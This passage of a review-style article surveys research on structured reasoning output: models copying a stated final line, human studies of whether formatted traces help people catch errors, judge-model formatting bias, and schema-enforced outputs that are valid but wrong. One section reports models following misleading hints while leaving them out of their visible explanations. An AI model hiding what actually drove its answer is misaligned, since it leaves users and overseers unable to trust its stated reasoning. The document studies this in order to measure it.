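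The last third of the reasoning contained both the final steps of the calculation and the line that stated the answer. When Garcia removed that line and kept the steps, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so most of the earlier drop had come from changing the stated answer.

Some models relied on the line. Replacing it with a neutral sentence lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27%, even with no errors in the steps. Qwen 2.5-32B still answered every question correctly.

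The position of the line also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the chain, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question. A stated answer seems to have the most influence just before the model gives its own.

Huang and colleagues found similar evidence by shuffling the answer options. Before reinforcement learning, their model chose the same option after the shuffle in only 31% of cases on one video test, 13% on another and 6% on a third. The researchers attribute this to reasoning that often ended with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C stands for a different option, so a model that copies the letter gives a different answer. The agreement reward raised the three rates to 75%, 30% and 17%.

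### Reading a chain and writing one

In Garcia's experiments, the models read a chain that was already complete, so the results do not show that models decide on an answer first and make up the steps afterwards when they write a chain themselves.

To test that possibility, Garcia let two models write their own reasoning, stopped them after each step and asked for the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. After the first step, it could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and Qwen 2.5-7B could answer only 4.1% of those it eventually solved. The models apparently needed most of their steps to work out the answer.

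When Garcia attached a wrong last line to reasoning that Qwen 2.5-3B had written earlier, the model followed that line 69% of the time, about as often as it did with chains from another source.

Garcia considers several explanations. Models may have learned that such a line is authoritative, complete a familiar pattern, or give extra weight to recent text. Training to follow instructions can't be the only cause, because a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training followed the wrong line 90% of the time. Following the line may also be a reasonable response to an ambiguous task, since someone given a finished solution and asked for the answer might report the result it states.

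The distinction matters for delayed formatting with a second call, because that call reads a finished draft. If the draft's steps are correct but its stated result is wrong, a small model is likely to copy the wrong result. The formatted output would then agree with the draft's last line but repeat its mistake.

### Edited drafts and undisclosed hints

In models with a thinking phase, researchers can edit the thinking draft before the model writes its visible answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes two properties that such edits can test: whether the draft's conclusion depends on the steps before it, and whether the visible answer depends on the draft. To test the second, the researchers change the draft's conclusion and check whether the answer changes with it and whether the model does further reasoning outside the draft. A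 model could pass one test and fail the other, for instance if its answer follows the draft's conclusion but the draft's steps don't support that conclusion.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that inserted new reasoning into models' thinking phase. The insertions strongly changed the outputs, so the written reasoning did affect the answer, although DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted plausible insertions. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, the models almost never mentioned it in explaining their answers. They mentioned plausible insertions more often, but most still did so infrequently.

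Other studies put a hint in the question. Suppose the cafeteria problem comes with a note that a professor believes the answer is 27. A model might adopt that number, write "23 - 2 = 21" and "21 + 6 = 27" to lead up to it, and answer 27. A judge would find the reasoning and the answer consistent because both give 27, even though neither mentions the note that actually led the model to that answer.

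In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the hinted answer instead of the right one. Young then searched the thinking phase and the visible answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking phase only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.3% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
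| Neither | 11.8% |

In about two thirds of the cases, someone who read only the visible answer would find no sign of the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap for 12 models, which mentioned hints in about 87.5% of thinking phases and 28.6% of visible answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 93% and 0%. Both papers search for keywords, which can show that a model mentioned the hint but not that it admitted to following it.

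An enforced reasoning section is part of the visible output and may leave out an influence that appears in the thinking phase. Developers who can't see the full thinking phase can't check for such omissions.

An explicit request can make models mention hints more often. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models that were not asked to mention the hint did so between 2% (GPT-5.2) and 57% (Qwen3-235B) of the time. Their omissions were not necessarily misleading, because in many cases the model gave the right answer despite the hint. With an explicit instruction, every model mentioned the hint every time. A "hints used" section might therefore reveal some influences, but a model required to fill it in may also list a hint that had no effect on its answer.

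### What a fixed conclusion section can guarantee

A developer can require the reasoning section to end with a conclusion in its own field:

```
  {
    "steps": "23 - 2 = 21 left after lunch. 21 + 6 = 27 after the purchase.",
    "conclusion": 27,
    "answer": 27
  }
```

Constrained decoding can ensure that the conclusion is present and has the right type. A program can then compare it with the answer without a judge model, and reject the output or ask the model again if they differ. The program can also copy the conclusion into the answer field so that the two always match, but the answer then provides no additional evidence that the conclusion is right.

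For multiple-choice questions, the schema could require a verdict of true or false for every option, and the program could build the answer from those verdicts. This would prevent all three mismatches between verdicts and answer that Lin and colleagues describe. In the example with multiples of 3, a model that marks 9, 12 and 14 as true could no longer report only A and B. It would get the question wrong, and its answer would show the mistake about 14.

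The format can't guarantee that the conclusion follows from the free text above it. A model could still calculate 3 + 6 = 9 in the steps and write 8 in the conclusion field. In Garcia's experiments, small models that read such a conclusion usually repeated it, so a separate conclusion field could make the error more likely to reach the answer. A person or another program has to check the steps to catch the error. Even that check would not show whether the model relied on the steps or on a hint it did not mention.

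## Human studies: are structured traces easier to read and check?

Since a schema can't ensure that the written steps are sound, a person often has to check them. A format could make the reasoning feel easier to read, help the reader understand it, or help the reader notice a wrong answer, and each of these effects needs to be measured separately. In the cafeteria problem, someone might find "23 - 2 = 21" under a neat heading clear, correctly explain that the model subtracted 2 and added 6, and still not notice that the cafeteria used 20 apples.

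### How readable people say a trace is

Researchers often call a model's written reasoning a trace. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, had 100 people rate traces for questions about overlapping events, such as where else someone worked while employed by a certain university. Each person saw one of four kinds of trace, for the same five questions:

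- the original reasoning of DeepSeek-R1
- a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- a verified trace, in which a program filled a short template with the correct time relation and the relevant fact

The table shows ratings from 1 to 5. The paper calls them medians, but values such as 3.46 look like averages.

| Statement or question | DeepSeek-R1 | Summary | Explanation | Verified |
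|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning helped me understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The researchers also trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of trace. The original DeepSeek-R1 traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, although people had rated them least readable. The verified traces, which people rated most readable, produced the lowest accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect the same text to work both as training data and as an explanation for users.

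Length may explain much of the difference in ratings. The prompt for the summaries asked for fewer than 100 words, according to *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a shorter paper on the same study. The verified traces were also short, whereas DeepSeek-R1 tends to write at length.

The verified traces were also correct, but a model can copy their layout and still make errors. After Qwen3-1.7B was trained on them, only 47% of the traces it generated gave the right time relation. Readers might have found these traces as clear as the verified ones, but the study did not test this.

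### What readers understand

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a structured display helps people understand long DeepSeek-R1 traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted each trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and wrote a one-sentence summary of each phase. Readers could open a phase to see the original text. Each of the 18 participants worked with three traces, one as raw text, one as nested boxes and one as a timeline.

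| Measure | Raw text | Boxes | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary of the strategy (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (median, in points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Readers who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Readers who judged the answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

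The displays gave readers a better overview, but partly by giving them the answers. They showed directly how much of the trace was checking, and readers could draw on the phase summaries when summarizing it themselves. Finding a particular step was a harder test of comprehension. The boxes helped readers slightly with this task, while the timeline seemed to hinder them.

Nearly everyone judged the answers correctly in all three conditions. Felder and colleagues attribute this to easy questions, which left little room for a display to improve accuracy. The displays did not save a significant amount of time either.

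Readers can also understand what a trace says without understanding how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which step in a trace had influenced a later one and compared their answers with the results of counterfactual tests. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. People can therefore share a plausible but wrong idea of how a trace works, and headings that make the steps look more connected might strengthen it.

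### Better ratings without better checking

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) measured both what people thought of a format and how well they checked answers with it. Llama 3.3 70B solved GSM8K problems in two formats, an ordinary chain of thought and a series of self-contained steps with tags for each step's goal, premises and intermediate result. An interactive display separated the tagged steps and let readers click on a reference to see which earlier steps the current one depended on.

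The 80 participants each saw one version and judged four answers, two of them wrong. If they rejected an answer, they could explain the mistake and the model would try again.

| Measure | Tagged steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

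Only the gains in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. Schröppel tested the ratings only for improvement, using one-sided tests, but used two-sided tests for the last two rows. The gain in usefulness would probably not have been significant in a two-sided test.

The correction rates cover only the people who recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, who were 13 of the 37 shown tagged steps (35%) and 24 of the 43 shown ordinary reasoning (56%). A gap in recognition this large would arise by chance slightly more than 5% of the time, so it is a reason for concern but not firm evidence of harm.

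The study also can't isolate the effect of the tags. In a separate test of the same model, tagged answers averaged 1,089 tokens and ordinary ones 345, and Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure. The two versions were also displayed differently, and because the model wrote them separately, the mistakes in one may have been easier to spot.

### Highlights and wrong answers

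The user study of Highlighted Chain of Thought avoids most of these problems because both groups read the same reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic and reading questions. In each answer, a model had tagged the facts it used. One group of readers saw the tags as coloured highlights, and the other saw the same answers with the tags removed. The 63 participants, all students, each judged ten answers and had at most two minutes per answer.

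| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct judgments when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct judgments when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Readers with highlights worked faster but missed 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for readers without them. The highlights apparently made readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept any answer. With highlights, the acceptance rate was 39 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 51 points higher without them.

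The wrong answers that readers accepted suggest why. In one, a football player kicks three field goals in the fourth quarter, but the model highlighted only two of them and answered 2. In another, it highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4100 instead of 4097. Highlights show where a number came from, but not whether a fact is missing or a calculation is correct. They may also draw readers' attention away from the parts that need checking.

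One scoring rule may exaggerate the effect. When a reader ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the judgment as "incorrect". If the answer was wrong, the reader got credit for catching the error, even if they had not noticed it. If the answer was right, the reader was marked as mistaken. Readers without highlights were slower, so this probably happened to them more often.

### When do highlights improve checking overall?

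Half of the answers in the study were wrong, but a good model makes fewer mistakes. If M is the share of answers the model gets right, the percentage of answers that readers judge correctly is:

```
  with highlights    = 84.5 x M + 54.8 x (1 - M)
  without highlights = 78.8 x M + 72.2 x (1 - M)
```

Highlights improve checking by 5.7 points when the model is right and worsen it by 17.4 points when the model is wrong. If M is the fraction of the time the model is right, the two effects cancel out when 5.7 × M = 17.4 × (1 - M), which gives M ≈ 0.75. Highlights therefore improve checking overall only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

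| Model's accuracy | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% |
| 75% | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| 95% | 83.0% | 78.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues made a similar estimate for 17 question sets and five models, and found an average improvement of 3.3 points. On a set about spatial relations, where the models scored between 59% and 72% with highlighting, estimated checking accuracy fell by about 2 points.

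The break-even point is approximate. Scores varied widely between participants, and with two groups of about 30 people, the 5.7-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, though the 17.4-point loss is less likely to be. If the gain is not real, highlights would not improve overall accuracy for any model.

Overall accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right:

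| Reader's mistake | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a right answer | 147 | 201 |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 23 | 14 |

With highlights, people reject 54 fewer right answers but accept 9 more wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer usually means someone has to spend time checking it again, while accepting a wrong one could mean that a patient gets the wrong dose. In this example, highlights do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a right one. That threshold is about three for a model that is right 90% of the time and about 32 for one that is right 99% of the time.

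These calculations assume that people check as well when mistakes are rare as when they are common. But readers who don't often see mistakes may stop looking for them, with or without highlights.

### Interactive steps that helped readers find errors

A larger study found that a structured display improved checking. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, used solutions to GSM8K problems, most with an error deliberately inserted in one step. One language model tagged the facts, steps and calculations, and another used the tagged text and a fixed template to produce each of four displays:

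- plain text
- interactive text, which shows one step at a time beside a summary of the problem
- lines of simplified program code
- a diagram that connects each value to the next

The three interactive displays used matching colours for the same quantity. Each of the 125 students saw one display and had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
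|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures, but the differences in time were not significant. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a mistake, but its separate comparisons between displays support both accuracy results.

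The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did, so a display could have raised the score just by making students more suspicious. The second column is more convincing, since naming the faulty step is hard without following the calculation. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about how often these displays lead people to reject correct work.

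Several differences could explain why these displays helped while highlights alone did harm. The interactive text and the diagram made students go through the solution step by step, and the task required them to find the faulty step. The students also had no time limit and may have learned to expect errors. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same highlights but making only one go through the steps in order.

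The ratings again did not match performance. Students gave both plain and interactive text low ratings for helping them understand the solution and find errors, but those with interactive text found the faulty step much more often. The mismatch in Schröppel's study went the other way, with people preferring the format that did not help them check.

Some displays mark suspected errors for the reader. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, which groups a trace into sections, colours suspected errors red and draws lines to the steps they affect. Sixteen users gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study had no comparison group. On 13 traces checked by hand, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, so a reader would have to dismiss more than two false alarms for every real error it caught.

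### Formatting as a cue of credibility

When people can't easily check an argument, they may rely on how it looks or sounds. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research finding that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers, while words such as "possibly" lower it. Headings and numbered steps may also affect trust, but none of the human studies above changed only the headings.

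The evidence is more direct for language models that judge other models' answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and +1 means the judge always chose the Markdown or longer answer.

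| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | -0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | -0.04 |

Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, which is not clearly different from an even split. On the same pairs, every model judge except GPT-4o chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. A study that uses a model to rate readability could therefore report a benefit that people would not notice.

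However, a judge that prefers the formatted version of two equally good answers won't necessarily choose a formatted answer that is wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three newer judges on mathematics problems. The wrong answer had step headings, labels and typeset equations, while the right answer was plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 98% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95% and Gemma 4 26B 91%. The judges would probably have made some of the remaining errors even without the formatting.

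Warning the judges about formatting lowered these scores slightly, while asking each judge to review its own verdict for bias raised the scores to between 96% and 98%. Invented citations swayed the judges much more than formatting did. When Yin and colleagues added them to wrong answers on general-knowledge questions, the judges chose the right answer only 79%, 71% and 51% of the time. The comparison is rough because a judge can recalculate a mathematical answer but has to know or look up a fact.

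Newer judges are not clearly less biased overall. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests with changes that should not affect a verdict. The median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of 100 verdicts beyond what would be expected by chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

Fact tags like those in the highlighting study also had mixed effects on model judges. With the tags, two Gemini models caught slightly more wrong answers and DeepSeek-R1 caught slightly fewer. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear evidence that the tags help a model check an answer.

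### The missing evidence on experts

In the human studies, people most consistently rate a structured format as easier and more useful. It can also help them grasp the overall strategy of a long trace. Its effect on catching errors ranges from a clear gain with interactive steps to a clear loss with highlights, so developers can't assume that a format with good ratings will help users catch more mistakes.

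Almost all of this evidence comes from students and online participants, who mostly checked school mathematics or short reading questions. Felder and colleagues consulted three machine learning specialists and one visualization researcher about their design, but these experts did not take part in the main experiment. Schröppel calls for larger studies in which domain experts evaluate reasoning on real tasks.

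Formatting may influence experts less, since a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, for example, can compare it with their own knowledge. But experts may be in a hurry and skip to the conclusion if a heading makes it easy to find. A diagnosis or a legal argument also often can't be checked just by repeating the steps, as a sum can.

To test whether headings make reasoning easier to check, researchers could give experts the same reasoning with and without headings, with errors appearing at a realistic rate. They could then count the errors experts miss separately from the correct reasoning they reject.

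## Tests of software interfaces: valid output with wrong content

A person who reads a model's reasoning has at least a chance of noticing a mistake. In many applications, however, a program acts on the output before anyone has read it. Suppose a user asks a calendar assistant for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model returns this:

```
  {
    "reasoning": "The user wants half an hour with Leo at two.",
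    "attendee": "Leo",
    "start_time": "14:00",
    "duration_minutes": 180
  }
```

A typical program handles the output in three steps:

1. It parses the text as JSON, and rejects the output or asks the model again if that fails.
2. It compares the fields with the schema. Here the attendee must be text, the time must have the form 00:00, and the duration must be a whole number of at least 1.
3. It reads the fields it needs and books the meeting.

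This output passes both checks, so Leo gets a three-hour meeting. The reasoning field contains the right length, but the program never reads it.

### More valid outputs, fewer right answers

*The Constraint Tax* (Jaideep Ray, May 2026) measured how often this kind of failure occurs. The main experiment tested three very small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion. Each model got 1,000 computer-generated problems of five kinds, such as two-step arithmetic and keeping track of who holds a key. In one condition the prompt requested JSON but nothing enforced it, and in another, constrained decoding enforced a schema with only an answer field.

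| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answers, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid outputs with the right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong outputs | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The third row shows the accuracy a program can use, which barely changed. Without the constraint, 385 of every 1,000 outputs were invalid, so a program could reject them and try again. With the constraint, almost all failed outputs passed the validity check, so a program could not use that check to reject them. Of the valid outputs, about 20% were correct without the constraint and 11% with it.

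The stable average also hides large differences between the models. Combining Ray's figures gives the share of outputs that were both valid and right:

| Model | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24% | 12% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 3% | 19% |

SmolLM2 gained from the constraint because it had done so badly without it. About 47% of its unconstrained outputs were valid, but only 3% were both valid and right. Ray's tables list its tax as zero because the paper's measure counts losses but not gains. Even for this model, valid but wrong outputs rose by 37 percentage points, because most of the outputs that the schema made valid had wrong answers. SmolLM2's accuracy also changed when different software enforced the same schema, while the Qwen results stayed about the same.

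Accuracy in arithmetic fell from 32% to 5%, probably in large part because the schema left no room for intermediate steps. When the prompt only requested JSON, nine out of ten correct arithmetic answers came in outputs that broke the schema. The models may have written their steps around the JSON. Two of the five kinds of problem were so hard for these models that accuracy was close to zero in both conditions.

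The schema also lowered the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 39% to 24% and raised its rate of valid but wrong outputs from 44% to 75%.

### The calendar test

In a second experiment, Ray gave 200 requests for calendar appointments to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model had to return an object with the title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. A program compared every field except the title with the request.

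The model got 183 of the 200 appointments right (91.5%) when prompted for JSON, and 96 (48.0%) when constrained decoding enforced the schema. All outputs were valid in both conditions, so broken JSON did not cause the difference.

| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 183 | 96 |
| Wrong duration only | 8 | 102 |
| Wrong topic only | 7 | 0 |
| Several wrong fields | 2 | 2 |

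All 104 failures under the schema included a wrong duration. In one, the model wrote 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting with Leo but got the date, time, attendee and topic right.

Lack of room for reasoning can't easily explain these errors, since the request states the duration and the model only has to copy it. Ray does not identify the cause. The errors are concentrated in one field, so they may come from a quirk in how this model and this decoder handle that number, and Ray did not repeat the calendar test with other software. The test is strong evidence that enforcing a schema can damage the content of valid output, but weak evidence about how often that happens.

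A stricter schema would have caught only some of these errors. One that allowed only 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes would have ruled out 180 but not an incorrect 60. A program that compared the duration field with the number in the user's request would have caught both.

### Adding a rationale or formatting later

Ray compared more interfaces in a smaller study, with four small models and 20 problems of each kind. One schema had a field for a short rationale along with the answer, and another interface used delayed formatting.

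| Interface | Valid | Valid and right |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested | 70.0% | 24.5% |
| Schema with answer only | 99.0% | 26.8% |
| Schema with rationale and answer | 97.8% | 36.5% |
| Delayed formatting | 100.0% | 40.7% |

The rationale field brought most of the improvement, as one would expect if the answer-only schema causes errors by leaving out the steps. Delayed formatting added about 17 more correct answers out of 400, yet 59% of its outputs were still valid but wrong. Ray treats this study as guidance for design rather than firm evidence.

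The calendar results also include delayed formatting, with 91.5% accuracy. A program only rewrote the objects from the condition that requested JSON, so this figure does not come from a separate test.

### Does this happen with larger models?

The problems in *The Constraint Tax* were synthetic, and the models were far smaller than those most commercial services use. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 8 billion parameters or more on extracting data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 99.3% of the time. The model got 79.8% of the individual values right, but only 46.9% of its outputs were right in every field.

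These figures overstate the errors somewhat, because the scoring required exact matches. For example, "United States" counted as wrong where the expected value was "American". The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could. The benchmark shows that valid but wrong output is common in larger models, but it can't show that the schema causes it, because it had no free-form condition for comparison.

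The choice of format can change how many errors stay hidden. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to turn spoken pizza orders into data that a program can read, with the same orders written in six formats. For "a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese", a format with symbols gives `p 1 +cheese pepperoni`, and one with ordinary words gives `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`. The table shows three of the formats for Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 1,357 orders written by people.

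| Format | Right | Valid but wrong | Unreadable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Symbols | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

JSON output almost never failed to parse, but more than three times as many wrong orders reached the kitchen with JSON as with the format that used ordinary words. The symbol format was slightly less accurate than JSON but arguably safer, because the program could detect more of the failures and ask the customer to repeat the order. Ordinary words helped especially with requests such as "no onions", which the model could write the way customers say them.

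### When the program misses a right answer

The opposite error, in which a scoring program misses a right answer, can make a format look more harmful than it is. If the program rarely accepts wrong answers, the effect on the format tax is:

```
  measured tax = real tax
                 + right answers missed in the format
                 - right answers missed in free form
```

Lee and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with a language-model judge on competition mathematics. For ten models without constrained decoding, the middle column shows the share of outputs that the automatic scoring rejected but the judge accepted.

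| Output | Right answers missed | Added to the tax, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Free form | 3.3% | – |
| JSON | 4.4% | 1.1 |
| XML | 4.9% | 1.6 |
| LaTeX | 5.8% | 2.5 |
| Markdown | 10.5% | 7.2 |

Automatic scoring would have made Markdown look about 7 points worse than it was. Many of the answers it missed differed from the key only in notation. For example, a model wrote "10%" where the key had 10, or left out the unit in "864 in²".

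A label can cause the same problem. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) used two programs to score 50 outputs of a small model that classified security logs. The strict program did not recognise the label "Threat Type:" and scored the model at 0% for threats, while the more tolerant one scored the same outputs at 76%. Both programs recognised the severity label, and both scored the model at 58% for severity.

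Sometimes the program rejects output because it follows the prompt. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a misleading hint seemed to lower accuracy from 38.5% to zero. The prompt had told the model to cite its source, but the program treated the citation marker as part of the answer. With the markers removed, all 800 answers were right, so the hint had only changed how often the model added a citation.

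Formatting errors affect strong models too. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistic puzzles, scores answers by their position, so a missing line can cause all the answers after it to be marked wrong. Light clean-up of the output raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 points.

The bias can also favour a format or a shorter style. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested whether models do better when they write more briefly, and found that some apparent gains arose because the program could find answers more easily in short outputs. The paper therefore reports no gain where the program found an answer in fewer than 95% of the ordinary outputs. Some apparent gains from training also arise because the program finds more answers. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), a model scored 21% on GSM8K before training when the label was required and 63.5% when it was not.

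More tolerant scoring can raise or lower measured accuracy. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), 96.8% of the outputs that a strict JSON parser rejected contained a readable verdict. Accepting these outputs raised accuracy on one type of claim from 48% to 73%, but lowered average accuracy on another from 79% to 72% because many recovered verdicts were wrong. Researchers therefore can't correct a score by assuming that rejected outputs are as accurate as the rest.

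One remedy is to have a language model extract the answers. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 such extractions and found one clear error and one doubtful case. In the clear error, the model being tested had changed its answer partway through and the extractor missed the change.

Strict scoring can also be justified. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, require answers in a specified format and acknowledge that scores may therefore reflect the ability to follow instructions as well as knowledge. They argue that a model often needs that ability to be useful at all. An unreadable answer is a real failure for a developer whose program has to read it, whatever the model knew, but it is a measurement error for a researcher testing whether a format harms reasoning.

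### What current interfaces guarantee

The companies' documentation describes several ways of separating data, reasoning and ordinary text:

| Interface | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JSON mode | Valid JSON, with some exceptions | Field names, types and values |
| Schema-enforced output | The required fields and types, unless the model refuses or runs out of tokens | Values |
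| Strict tool use | A tool name and inputs that fit the schema | The choice of tool and the values |
| Thinking phase | Any reasoning arrives separately from the answer | Whether the reasoning is visible, sound or faithful |
| Text alongside a tool call | Nothing about the text, which follows no schema | Whether the text is there and matches the call |

None of these interfaces guarantees a correct answer. OpenAI warns that schema-enforced output "can still contain mistakes" and that the model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. The service also requires every field to be present, which makes invented values more likely. A developer can allow "null" in a field and tell the model when to use it.

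Providers differ in whether they can enforce limits on numbers. OpenAI's service can enforce a minimum and a maximum for most models. Anthropic's can't, so its software libraries move these limits into the field's description, and some also check the finished output. A developer who skips that check may receive a number outside the limits in output that the service accepts as valid.

Programs need to handle refusals separately. OpenAI returns them in their own field. Anthropic's service returns a refusal with the same status code as a successful response and gives the reason in another field. A program that checks only the status code could treat a refusal as data.

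According to Anthropic, thinking tokens count toward the output limit, so long reasoning could use up the limit before the JSON is complete. Anthropic's schema-enforced output also can't be combined with its citation feature, so readers can't use those citations to check a value against the source.

Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs* (2024) that a model could return ordinary text together with a function call, whereas schema-enforced output contained only the JSON. If the text comes before the call, the model can use it to write out the steps of a solution. A forced function call may leave no room for these steps, as with GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics.

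Services may also reject a schema. *ExtractBench* (2026) used a complex schema for résumés. Models produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when the schema was only in the prompt. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refused to enforce the schema, so attempts with enforcement produced no valid output.

### What to measure besides validity

Ray recommends tracking accuracy and valid but wrong outputs separately from validity, and testing a plain request for JSON before enforcing a schema. Together with the other studies, this suggests that an operator should measure:

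- **Usable accuracy:** the share of all outputs that are both valid and right.
- **Valid but wrong outputs:** their share of all outputs, and which fields contain the errors. An average over all fields would have hidden how many of Ray's appointments had the wrong duration.
- **Visible failures:** refusals, cut-off outputs, broken JSON and schema violations, each counted separately. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* adds that one output can have several faults, so removing a code fence may only reveal a field that is too long.
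- **Missed answers:** the share of rejected outputs that contain a right answer, based on a sample that someone reads. The operator should check this for each format, because a difference between formats distorts the comparison.
- **Reasoning–answer agreement:** how often the answer field contradicts the reasoning field, if the schema has both.

These measurements should come from the software that will be used. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran one model on the same five business tasks through five software libraries and a plain connection. Nearly all outputs fit the schema with three of the libraries, but far fewer did with the other two and the plain connection, which brought the overall rate down to 68%.
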